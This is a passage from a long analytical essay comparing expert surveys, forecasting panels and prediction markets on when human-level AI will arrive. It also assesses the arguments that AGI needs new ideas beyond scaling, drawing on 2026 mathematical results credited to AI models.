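The 50% date for human-level AI was 2061 in the 2016 round and 2060 in the 2022 round. It then fell by 13 years, to 2047, in the 14 months during which ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out. The 50% date for every occupation becoming automatable fell from 2164 to 2116 over the same period.

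Other surveys found similar dates. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), experts gave even odds of human-level AI by around 2040 to 2050. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a survey from late 2019, found even odds by 2060. It also resurveyed some people who had answered in 2016. Their combined date had moved from 2062 to 2076, but the group was too small for the change to be statistically significant. Sarma and colleagues knew of no newer large survey in early 2026, so the most quoted expert date is older than the first reasoning models.

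The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) asked more directly about scaling in a survey of 475 people, two thirds of them from universities and about a fifth students. On the AGI question, 76% thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI.

The 76% may not be a share of all 475 respondents, because they chose which themes to answer. About 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on robots and other embodied AI. If a similar share answered the AGI questions, the 76% is a share of roughly 150 to 260 people who were interested enough to answer.

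"Current approaches" is also vague. AAAI carried out the study between summer 2024 and spring 2025, when reasoning models were new, and some respondents may have been thinking of a larger version of GPT-4. The question also had no date, so someone could think that scaling will fail and still expect AGI soon, if they think the missing idea will be found soon.

### A standing panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes LEAP, a panel of 339 experts from computer science, industry, economics and policy research whom the Forecasting Research Institute surveys repeatedly. About 60 superforecasters, people with a record of high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, answer the same questions, as do members of the public.

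The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the panel's AGI forecasts from April and May 2026. The definition of AGI requires that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, a commercially available system outperform a worker at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The system may cost at most five times as much as the worker.

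The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

It would be easy to read this as even odds of AGI by 2050, but the date applies only if AGI arrives this century. The overall chance by 2050 is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. Overall odds reach 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, and a straight line between the experts' figures for 2050 and 2065 puts that in about 2057. (This is rough, since the median answers to two questions needn't come from the same people.)

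Defining AGI by what the panel will agree on avoids an argument about who decides, but it can cause confusion. In the first round, the Forecasting Research Institute asked what share of panellists would describe progress up to 2030 as slow, moderate or rapid. The average expert answered 23% for "rapid", and the institute reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. The two are different, because someone who is certain that progress will be moderate may still expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid. The institute corrected its report after readers objected (see the comments on its *Introducing LEAP*). The 2026 question does ask for a probability, but it is the probability that a majority of panellists will be convinced.

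### Forecasting sites

On the website Metaculus, anyone can submit a forecast and change it later. In October 2026, about 1,900 people had forecast when the first "general AI system" would be announced, and the median forecast was November 2030. Half the probability was between March 2028 and October 2036. For a "weakly general" system, which has to pass easier tests, the median was September 2027.

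These questions depend on a fixed list of tests. The stronger one requires a single system to pass a two-hour Turing test, in which judges exchange text, images and audio with the system and with people and try to identify the machine. According to Sarma and colleagues, the criteria also include robotics. A system that does most office work could therefore fail because it can't handle physical objects, while a system that passes could still be unable to run a project for six months.

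Traders on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, bet on the same criteria. In April 2026, Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* showed an expected year of 2036. Much of the gap between this and 2030 may arise because Manifold reports a mean rather than a median. A small chance of a very late date can make the mean years later while hardly affecting the median. If there were a 60% chance of 2030 and a 40% chance of 2045, the median would be 2030 and the mean would be 2036.

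Another market, Manifold's *AGI When?*, had an expected year of 2046 in May 2026, although it requires only that an AI pass a high-quality Turing test. One trader called it "fundamentally flawed". Someone has to run the test, and companies train their best models not to pose as human. The price therefore reflects doubts about the test as well as about AI.

### Why the dates are decades apart

| Respondents | What has to happen | Middle date |
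|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 2047 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2116 |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists (if this happens before 2100) | 2050 |
| LEAP superforecasters, 2026 | The same | 2047 |
| Metaculus users, October 2026 | One system passes a list of tests | 2030 |
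| Manifold traders, April 2026 | The same list | 2036 (mean) |

Some of these differences are reasonable because the forecasts have different targets. Others come from how the question was asked. Grace and colleagues gave half their respondents three probabilities and asked for the year matching each one. They gave the other half three dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and asked for the probability by each date. Answers in the first format implied a 50% chance that AI could do every task by 2040, 17 years away. Answers in the second implied the same chance by 2057, 34 years away. Nobody knows which format is more accurate, so Grace and colleagues weighted them equally.

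The gap of nearly 70 years between tasks and occupations is harder to explain. Before the question about every occupation, respondents forecast when AI could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have brought obstacles to mind that "every task" did not. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption, but few researchers can have expected a disruption large enough to add that many years.

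The forecasts also depend on who responds. Respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia put the date when machines would outperform people at every task 11 years earlier than other respondents did.

Because wording affects the answers this much, changes between rounds of one survey are more informative than any single date. The shift from 2060 to 2047 is smaller than the 17-year gap between formats, but wording probably doesn't explain it, since both rounds used the same two formats. In 2023, even the format that produced later dates gave an estimate of 34 years away, compared with 37 years for the two formats combined in 2022.

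### Forecasts of test scores

No AGI forecast has come true yet, so only shorter-term predictions can show how accurate forecasters are. Experts have mostly underestimated progress on benchmarks. In late 2025, LEAP's median expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. An earlier study by the institute found that experts and superforecasters had also underestimated progress on MMLU and two other benchmarks.

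The experts' programming forecast was less wrong than it looks because, as a reader pointed out, the set had only 15 hard problems. They forecast a score of 14%, or about two problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five, three more than that. Earlier models had each solved at most one, but between them they had solved three different ones.

The panel's forecasts of METR's time horizons are a better guide to how experts think. In spring 2026, the longest 80% horizon was about 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year and eight hours by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos.

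Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in just over eight months is a doubling about every seven months, the same as the long-run trend. Growth from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to eight at the end of 2030 is about 1.2 doublings in four years, or more than three years per doubling. The experts therefore predicted that the trend would continue for a few months and then slow sharply. If it had continued at the long-run rate, the horizon would have reached eight hours in September 2027. Some experts may have expected METR to run out of long tasks to measure, but many probably thought that AI progress was about to stall. The superforecasters expected a milder slowdown, with the horizon reaching eight hours in 2028.

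### The Millennium Prize question

The most striking errors concern mathematics. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, AI researchers gave AI a 50% chance of proving theorems publishable in top journals within 22 years, and of solving famous open problems, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, within 27 years. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose the seven Millennium problems in 2000, and by the time of the survey mathematicians had solved one, the Poincaré conjecture.

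AI reached both milestones in about three years. In October 2026, OpenAI announced 722 manuscripts, each solving a well-known open problem (Häggström, 2026, *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*). On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that an unreleased model had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers and one of the seven problems. Computer checking has verified the proof, and the explanation runs to more than 250,000 pages. Häggström writes that the announcement was a huge surprise, even after the October results.

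LEAP had asked 277 experts about this in August and September 2025. The question was whether AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize Problem. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) gives the results:

| By the end of | Median expert | Middle half of experts |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 3% to 20% |
| 2030 | 20% | 10% to 50% |
| 2040 | 60% | 30% to 81% |

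A quarter of the experts gave a chance of 30% or less by 2040, and a tenth gave 10% or less. Experts with low forecasts often argued that solving the problems would take deep conceptual breakthroughs that language models could not make. Many with high forecasts relied on progress on mathematics tests and on a remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that his company was close to solving one of the problems.

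The exact rules matter, though, because a problem counts as solved only when the Clay Institute accepts the solution, at least two years after publication. For the Poincaré conjecture, acceptance took more than seven years. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that he gave only 2% for 2027 because of this rule. The Riemann proof cannot count before late 2028, so a low forecast for 2027 will turn out to be correct even if the forecaster badly underestimated AI. A panel of five mathematicians must also agree that AI's contribution was original, important and probably indispensable, but this condition should be easier to meet.

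Mayland gave a probability of 40% for 2030, twice the median expert's. Forecasters often measure accuracy using the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% to every question scores 0.25. If the Clay Institute accepts the proof in time, Mayland's forecast will score 0.36 and the median expert's 0.64.

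The forecasts for 2040 look less bad, since an event with a 60% chance should happen more often than not, but they were wrong about how soon it would happen. If the 2040 question resolves positively, the result will favour someone who gave 81% over someone who gave 30% by a factor of 2.7. That single result would be useful evidence against the sceptics, but far from conclusive.

Metaculus users did no better. As of June 2026, the median forecast for *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), a question about the Millennium problems, was December 2035. The question had only 17 forecasters, and it requires publication in a peer-reviewed journal, which could take a while for a proof of this length. On a simpler question by the user isinlor (2020), forecasters in November 2025 gave a 38% chance that AI would solve the next Millennium problem.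 In a post quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky complained after the proof that forecasters had "still had Riemann at 2035" a week earlier.

### Forecasts that came too early

These examples could suggest that forecasters always underestimate AI, but plenty of well-known predictions have failed in the other direction. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 of them, five of which it had settled by September. The one success was a gold medal for AI at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The four failures were all too early:

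- Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that radiologists would become obsolete.
- Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code in 2025.
- Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
- Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

The site's five predictions are a very small sample, chosen for being attention-grabbing, and three of the four people who made them run AI companies and benefit from excitement about AI. It is plausible, though, that forecasts have been too low for performance on tests and too high for AI replacing people at work. The measurable predictions in *AI 2027*, which covered company revenues as well as test scores, also came true more slowly than forecast.

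Metaculus's AGI dates have slipped as well. In February 2025, the median forecast for *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) was April 2030, and by October 2026 it was seven months later. The median for *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* was 11 December 2026 in December 2024, and has since become about nine months later. Over the same period, AI beat expectations on one benchmark after another. Either the forecasters decided that those benchmarks mattered less for AGI than they had thought, or they realised how long it would take someone to run the tests that the questions require.

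Experts also get the order of events wrong. The researchers in the 2023 survey expected AI to be able to install the electrical wiring in a new house in 17 years, five years before it could prove publishable theorems, but AI proved such theorems first. When asked which occupations would be among the last that machines could take over, they named computer and mathematical jobs more than any other kind, and AI has since advanced fastest in those fields. Mayland had considered this kind of mistake, and mentions Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people are often easy for machines, and the reverse.

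Moving every forecast date earlier would not correct a forecast that puts the milestones in the wrong order. If AI masters mathematics decades earlier than forecast but learns physical or open-ended work when forecast, the date when it can do most cognitive work may hardly change.

### Whether the record carries over to AGI

The Forecasting Research Institute hopes to identify the panel's most accurate forecasters and see what else they believe. The plan is sensible, but the questions settled so far would mostly pick out optimists, since anyone who gave high forecasts for every benchmark in 2025 and 2026 would have looked skilled without any special knowledge. The benchmark surprises also probably share a cause, the rapid improvement of reasoning models, so they are weaker evidence than the same number of independent surprises would be.

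Questions on which optimistic forecasts could turn out too high would be a better test. One such question is what share of American ride-hailing trips will be in driverless cars in 2027. The share was about 0.27% in late 2024. The median expert forecast was 7.3%, while Mayland forecast 2.2% because he expected regulation and manufacturing to slow the technology down.

A large sample doesn't solve the problem either, since averaging cancels only the errors that people don't share. If ρ is the correlation between any two people's errors, the typical error of the average of n forecasts is:

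error of the average = error of one person × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If the errors in people's forecasts have a correlation of 0.5 (a value chosen for illustration), averaging 100 people's forecasts reduces the error to 71% of one person's, and so does averaging 1,714. The size of the 2023 survey makes it a precise measure of what AI researchers believed, but not of when AGI will arrive.

Shared errors are likely because everyone sees much the same evidence. LEAP's experts, superforecasters and members of the public gave similar answers on the Millennium problems, and in their explanations the forecasters cited the same test results and the same remark by Hassabis. Surveys, markets and compute-based models also aren't very independent of one another, since ChatGPT and the AI models that followed influenced all three. Their agreement on earlier AGI dates therefore partly counts the same news three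 times. This weakens Sarma and colleagues' argument that the move towards earlier dates is a stronger signal because it appears in three independent methods.

But experts do more than extend trend lines. Extending METR's trend would have put the eight-hour horizon in 2027. The experts put it in 2030 because they expected obstacles, and the AAAI respondents who doubted scaling presumably did too. Experts know the research problems at first hand, so their judgement could be valuable, but that depends on whether the obstacles are real.

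In 2025, LEAP also asked its experts to predict what share of the panel would consider each of several weaknesses of AI serious at the end of 2030. The median prediction was 20% for long-term memory, 30% for shallow reasoning and 50% for generalising to unfamiliar problems. It was highest, at 55%, for a category that combined metacognition with continual learning. One forecaster wrote of that category, "I don't know how to solve this with RL" (reinforcement learning), and thought that fundamental advances were needed.

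## Arguments that new ideas are needed, and how they have fared

Many people who think AGI needs something that more compute won't provide share that forecaster's doubt. They disagree about whether what's missing is learning on the job, learning from less data, a model of the physical world, reliable logic, or the ability to invent concepts. The evidence has supported some of these arguments more than others.

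### Why more compute might be enough

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made the best-known case for compute in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He concluded from 70 years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective", and that built-in expertise helps for a while but then holds research back. Chess researchers spent years programming human strategy into their machines, but the computer that beat the world champion in 1997 relied mainly on massive search. In speech recognition, statistical methods overtook programs built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract.

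Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, calls his version of the scaling hypothesis the "Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". He wrote it down in 2017, and in February 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he still believed it. In his view, only a few things matter much, mainly compute, plenty of varied data, long training, and an objective that keeps producing gains as developers scale it up. Predicting text is one such objective and reinforcement learning is another, so he sees reasoning models as a continuation of the same approach.

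This view has a good record, but it is weaker support for language models than people often assume. *The Bitter Lesson* is about which kind of method wins in the long run, and another method could replace the one that uses the most compute today. Sutton expects something else to overtake language models. They learn mostly from what people have written, which he considers another way of building in human knowledge. He wants systems that learn from their own experience instead.

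### Learning stops when training ends

Developers normally fix a model's weights before release, so whatever the model picks up during a conversation is lost afterwards unless someone saves it as text and feeds it back in. Patel, who hosts the Dwarkesh Podcast, argued in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025) that this is a huge bottleneck. He had spent over a hundred hours building small AI tools for his show and found it "genuinely hard to get normal humanlike labor out of LLMs" (large language models). He compared the problem to teaching the saxophone by letting a student try once, sending them away, and giving the next student written notes on what went wrong, and argued that no notes would be good enough.

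Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, made the same complaint on Patel's podcast that October, saying, "You can't just tell them something and they'll remember it." He expected fixing AI agents' weaknesses to take about a decade. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton goes further and puts language models at roughly a quarter of intelligence. He and Javed argue that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent has to keep updating what it knows.

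If new ideas are needed for models to keep learning from experience, current models should do well on self-contained tasks and badly in jobs where knowledge builds up over months. Most published measurements can't test this. METR's time horizons, for example, don't account for the advantage people gain by staying in a job. The psychometric test by Hendrycks and colleagues does include lasting memory, and GPT-5 scored zero on that part.

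In his newsletter Interconnects, Nathan Lambert replied to Patel that continual learning, as Patel describes it, is "a systems problem rather than a learning problem". He argued that a model doesn't need to change its weights if software gives it the right information at the right moment. He expected better handling of context in 2026 and something that feels like rapid adaptation in 2027. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* quotes Amodei saying in August 2025 that Anthropic had some evidence on continual learning, and that he thought the problem would prove easier than it looks.

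Some models can take in about a million tokens at once, or roughly 750,000 words. At 250 words a minute, a person would need 50 hours to read that much. Memory files, in which an agent keeps notes for later sessions, extend this further. So these workarounds can probably replace a new employee's first week or two of reading. They seem less able to replace a year of practice, because much of what an experienced worker knows has never been written down.

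Training a network on new material by updating its weights tends to overwrite what it learned before, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Sutton says this is "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backprop, an algorithm his group developed. It keeps resetting a small number of little-used units so that the network stays able to learn. The group's main published experiments, from 2024, mostly addressed a related problem, in which a network gradually loses its ability to learn anything new, and they used networks far smaller than today's language models. They leave open whether the method would cure catastrophic forgetting in large language models.

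In December 2025, Patel wrote on the Dwarkesh Podcast site about the thousands of practice environments developers were buying to train models in skills such as using a web browser or Excel. He argued that either models would soon learn on the job, making this practice pointless, or they wouldn't, "which means AGI is not imminent".

Patel has since changed his forecast. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he writes that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. By November, he expected AI that matches the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027. He still maintains, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), that the learning capabilities models lack "do in fact impair their productivity". But his view of AI research has changed to include a possibility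 that his dilemma left out. If models trained on checkable problems can automate that research, they may not need to learn like people first, because they could work out how to build a system that does.

### Models need far more data than people

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, told Patel in November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He thought that a hundred times more scale would make a difference but not transform everything, and that the field was returning to an "age of research".

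People learn from far less data than language models do. By a common estimate, a child hears or reads fewer than 100 million words by about age 13. The language model Chinchilla trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, at least 10,000 times as much, and newer models have used far more. Some of that extra text gives models breadth that no child has, such as fluency in dozens of languages. But people also learn individual skills from few examples, as when a teenager learns to drive in tens of hours.

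Sutskever thinks today's models resemble a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best in the world. Most people would expect a better career for a second student who practises for only 100 hours and also does well. He used this comparison to explain why models can do so well on tests and then, at work, fix one bug by introducing another.

The main evidence for his view is that the models' abilities are uneven. They have improved fastest where developers can generate endless practice problems with checkable answers, and METR found in its November update that they were much weaker at tasks that need judgement. The results in mathematics are harder for him to explain. A student who had only drilled for competitions shouldn't be able to solve famous research problems, yet AI went from competition problems to famous research problems in about a year.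 It isn't clear how much of this progress came from generalisation, because companies keep their training data secret and may have trained heavily on research-level proofs.

Amodei replies that a child doesn't start from nothing. Evolution shaped the brain over hundreds of millions of years, while a model starts with random weights, so he places pre-training somewhere between evolution and an individual's learning. That narrows the gap for seeing, moving and perhaps language. The argument is weaker for algebra or programming, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them, as Sutskever had already argued.

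A more practical answer is that learning efficiency may not matter. Each generation of people has to learn a skill from scratch, but a company can train a model once and run millions of copies. Even if the model needs 10,000 times as much practice as a person, the company can still profit by selling it to enough customers. This argument works for accountancy but fails for problems that have come up only twice and for new fields with hardly any data, which make up a good deal of valuable cognitive work.

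### The physical world and errors that build up

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has said for years, including on the Big Technology podcast in 2025, that scaling up language models won't lead to human-level AI. He left Meta in late 2025 to start a company that builds "world models", systems that learn to predict what will happen in the physical world.

One of his reasons is the amount of information in text. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerves carry two megabytes a second, the child has received:

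16,000 × 3,600 × 2 million ≈ 1.2 × 10^14 bytes

Yann LeCun argues that a four-year-old has taken in about as much data through vision as all the text used to train a large language model, which would take a person hundreds of thousands of years to read. He concludes that text alone can't supply enough knowledge of the world. But bytes are a poor measure of knowledge, because one moment of vision looks almost the same as the next. People who are blind from birth receive far less visual data and still develop ordinary intelligence, though they have touch and movement.

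In early 2022, LeCun also wrongly predicted that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn that pushing a table moves the object on it. He argued that no text explains this because it is too obvious to write down. Within a year, ChatGPT could correctly predict what would happen to the object. A weaker version of his view has held up better. GPT-5 earned full marks for reading and writing on the psychometric test but only 4 points out of 10 for vision, even though developers now train models on images as well as text. How much this matters for AGI depends on the definition. If AGI means an AI that can do most cognitive work, it doesn't have to fix pipes, but it may have to judge from a photograph whether a repair will hold.

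His other reason is mathematical. A language model writes one token at a time, and each token might introduce an error. If the model can never recover from an error, the chance that the answer is right shrinks with every token. At an error rate of 1% per token, a 1,000-token answer has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of being right. The arithmetic is correct, but the assumption that errors are permanent has not held up, because reasoning models often detect an error and go back. If a model corrects 99% of its errors, the effective error rate falls to 0.01%, and the chance that a 1,000-token answer is right rises to about 90%.

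The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is an extreme test of LeCun's argument that small errors compound. It consists of 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. If each line had even a one-in-a-million chance of an uncorrected error, the chance that the whole proof was right would be about 1 in 24 million. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct within a day, after several independent checking programs had accepted it. LeCun's argument still applies when nobody can tell that a step was wrong until much later, such as in a research plan built on a bad assumption.

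### Symbols, logic and causes

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued since the 1990s that neural networks learn patterns from examples but don't reliably learn the general rules behind them. He therefore expects them to fail when a problem looks different from their training data, even if the same rule applies. He advocates neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols and logic.

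In 2025, Gary Marcus found support in *The Illusion of Thinking*, a study by researchers at Apple. It tested reasoning models on puzzles of increasing difficulty. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. A stack of n discs takes at least 2^n − 1 moves. The models solved small stacks but failed almost completely at ten discs, which take at least 1,023 moves. Giving them the solution method didn't help. Marcus concluded that language models are "no substitute for good well-specified conventional algorithms".

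Critics pointed out that some of the study's river-crossing puzzles had no solution, and that few people would get through the 1,023 moves of a ten-disc Tower of Hanoi by hand without a mistake. They also noted that the models could write a short program that solved the Tower of Hanoi for any number of discs. Marcus replied that a model that writes and runs a program is using a symbolic system, so he counts its success as evidence for neurosymbolic AI.

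Sceptics can also reasonably count the Riemann proof as a success for hybrid systems, since a neural network proposed the steps and a symbolic program checked them. But Marcus's original claim was about what neural networks can do, and here a network produced a chain of formal reasoning longer than any person could write. The checker only accepted or rejected it. The advice to connect networks to exact tools has worked well, but the sceptics' prediction that networks would fail at long, exact reasoning without a redesign has fared badly.

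His claim about causes is harder to test. Observations alone generally can't separate causes from correlations. A model trained only on data showing that people with umbrellas get wet more often can't determine whether umbrellas cause this. But text also contains reports of experiments and causal explanations, so a language model can learn a great deal about causes second-hand. Agents can also run experiments, at least on a computer. Neither helps much with a new causal question that takes years of data from the outside world to settle.

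### Recombining old ideas

The remaining argument is that models can reason and even discover things, but only by rearranging ideas people have already had. Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, argued in *Foom & Doom* (2025) that language models won't become AGI and that a different, more brain-like learning algorithm will. His standard for originality is what human brains did when they produced language, mathematics and industry without an earlier civilisation to imitate, and he doubts that language models could do the same.

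Mathematics was a natural place to test this, since a proof of an open problem can't already be in the training data. The Riemann hypothesis seemed an especially good test. In March 2026, the mathematician Terence Tao told Patel that people prize such problems because "a new type of mathematics has to be created" to solve them, or a new connection found between unconnected areas. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) quotes this and adds that Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

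It came in November. Levent Alpöge's own account, quoted by Mowshowitz, gives some idea of how he and Claude divided the work. Alpöge was trying to combine two quite different ideas that had worked together in a simplified setting, and he guided the work to a similar situation for the real problem. The argument derives from the mathematician Sergei Stepanov's method for an easier version of the hypothesis. That method depends on a property called multiplicity, which is hard to find among whole numbers. The ideas from the simplified setting led Alpöge and Claude to try imitating multiplicity with a chain of theta lifts, a known technique in number theory. Claude suggested using √X links for a sum over the numbers up to X, which means a thousand links for a sum up to a million. Alpöge expected this one line to make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs", and he wrote that "Claude far outpaced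 me near the finish line".

By this account, the proof joined known methods in a way that nobody had thought of. Tao had allowed for exactly that when he mentioned new connections, so the proof could be a great achievement and still be a recombination. (Alpöge works for Anthropic, which benefits from the story, but he also claims the guiding idea for himself.)

Other results also suggest originality. Before the full proof, an unreleased version of Claude had tried and failed to settle the Riemann hypothesis, but in the process it made progress on a narrower question about the function at the centre of the hypothesis. James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford, told Scientific American that the narrower question had needed "a new real idea, which this new result seems to provide". Anthropic described the work more modestly, as extending the reach of mathematicians' ideas.

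In September 2026, OpenAI solved another Millennium problem, Navier-Stokes, which concerns the equations for fluid flow. Williams reports that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, announced a stronger solution in November. The problem is unlikely to have been neglected, because each Millennium problem carries a million-dollar prize.

The invariant subspace problem is whether every operation of a certain kind on an infinite-dimensional space must leave some smaller part of the space in place. An internal Claude model showed in December that the answer is no, by constructing an operation that doesn't. Go Check Yourself rebuilt the formal proof from scratch and ran it through three separate checkers, all of which accepted it (*GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem*, 2026). The model could build on known counterexamples in a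 broader class of spaces, but mathematicians had had those for decades without solving this problem.

Models don't seem to be copying human proofs. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) compared the earlier results that AI and human proofs rely on. AI proofs resembled one another nearly twice as closely as they resembled human ones, and they were more likely to differ from human proofs on more complex propositions. Changing the prompt made little difference. This is mixed evidence of originality, because AI proofs differ from human ones but are also similar to each other, so a thousand runs of a model may explore fewer routes than a thousand mathematicians would.

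### What the proofs leave open

Together, these results refute the claim that language models can only repeat or lightly rearrange what they have read. Most human proofs also combine known methods, so defenders of the recombination argument can't dismiss the results just because every ingredient was old. If every such proof counts as "recombination", no result could count against their argument. Sceptics need to say in advance what would count as a new concept. Demis Hassabis has suggested a good test, which is to train a model on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

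A new concept in mathematics often appears as a definition, and the theorems then follow easily. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) writes that the proof of what he considers his second-best theorem takes only a few pages once the preliminaries are right. Solving famous problems doesn't directly test the ability to come up with new concepts, because somebody else has already supplied the definitions and the question. Anyone trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis, for example, starts from a question Bernhard Riemann posed in 1859.

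In *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), Tao thinks AI is least able to speed up what he calls canonicalization, the work mathematicians do after someone finds a proof. They restate the result in its natural generality, replace the first proof with the right one, and connect the result to neighbouring ones. He adds that AI's success in mathematics depends on this work, since models train on theories that people have spent centuries refining in this way. If he is right, AI should do less well in subjects where nobody has done this work, which include most subjects outside mathematics.

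It is too early to say whether the Riemann proof contains a new concept. No person has read all of it. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". Alpöge expects others to simplify the proof greatly. If the short version relies on an idea that mathematicians then use elsewhere, the case that the proof contains a new concept will be much stronger.

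People still choose most of the problems. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that human researchers "set the agenda, supply the initial strategies" and have to make sense of the results. This may partly be habit, since few people have asked a model to decide what mathematicians should work on next. The answer would also be hard to score. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) argues that proof became important to mathematics because it was the only way to check intuitions on a large scale. Most fields have no such check. Williams suggests that we could end up with models that solve the hardest problems in mathematics but "struggle to plan a wedding".

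The 2026 results should make forecasters much more confident that AI can have good ideas when a computer can check them, but they are much weaker evidence that AI can tell which ideas are good without such a check.

### Whether reasoning models were a breakthrough

Many people on both sides think the last few years proved them right, usually because they classify reasoning models differently. In 2023, a sceptic could say that predicting text would never produce reliable reasoning, while an optimist could say that large transformers would learn to reason without a new design. Developers then turned large transformers into reasoning models by adding reinforcement learning. The sceptic can point to the new kind of training, and the optimist to the unchanged network design.

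Reasoning models were built from existing ideas. Reinforcement learning is decades old, and researchers had shown by 2022 that models do better when prompted to work step by step. If a breakthrough has to be a new principle, reasoning models don't qualify. For forecasting, it makes more sense to define a breakthrough as a gain that couldn't have been predicted from the earlier trend. Reasoning models meet that definition, since by June 2026 the best model was almost three years ahead of Epoch AI's trend for models without reasoning training. The idea behind them was still fairly simple, and it needed a lot of compute to work.

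Whether AGI needs a new idea depends partly on what counts as one. Suppose a company solves continual learning by letting each copy of a model update a small part of its weights overnight, using that day's work. Sutton might call this the missing idea, while Amodei might call the same system a bit of engineering on top of scaling. A claim that AGI "needs a breakthrough" is of little use for predicting dates without an estimate of how hard the breakthrough will be to find.

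### Scaling can fall short without AGI being far off

The claim that scaling isn't enough doesn't imply that AGI is a long way off, though people often take it that way. Sutskever thinks scaling needs new ideas, but in 2025 he guessed that a system able to learn like a person was 5 to 20 years away. Karpathy's estimate of a decade falls within that range. In early 2026, he wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since", which shows how quickly a weakness can stop mattering. Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, though he still believes that models lack a basic ability to learn.

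Even if present methods are enough in principle to reach human-level AI, they might still need more compute or data than anyone can afford, as the largest estimates from the Direct Approach imply.

A sceptic who forecasts a late date because something is missing has to argue that the missing piece will be hard to find. That argument is weaker because many well-funded people are now looking for it and AI may help them. AI is well suited to some of the search, since a program can test a new learning algorithm in hours by training small models on one task after another and measuring what they remember. Testing whether the algorithm lets a model get better at a job over six months is slower, because the full test takes six months and somebody has to judge whether the work improved.

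## How large past advances in method were, and how often they came

Past advances in method give some idea of how hard it might be to find one that is still missing. Researchers have estimated how large the main advances were and how often they came, but both are hard to measure.

### Separating better methods from more compute

The usual measure of a new method is its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which it cuts the compute needed for a given level of performance. If a new method needs half as much compute as the old one to reach the same loss, its gain is 2. But developers tend to adopt new methods and train larger models at the same time, so it's hard to tell which caused an improvement.

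Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, separated the two statistically, using the size, training data and loss on standard collections of text of about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023. They took the loss formula from Hoffmann and colleagues and assumed that better methods act like a larger model and more data, with effective model size and effective data each growing by a fixed percentage every year. They estimated algorithmic progress as the growth rate that best fitted the observed losses.

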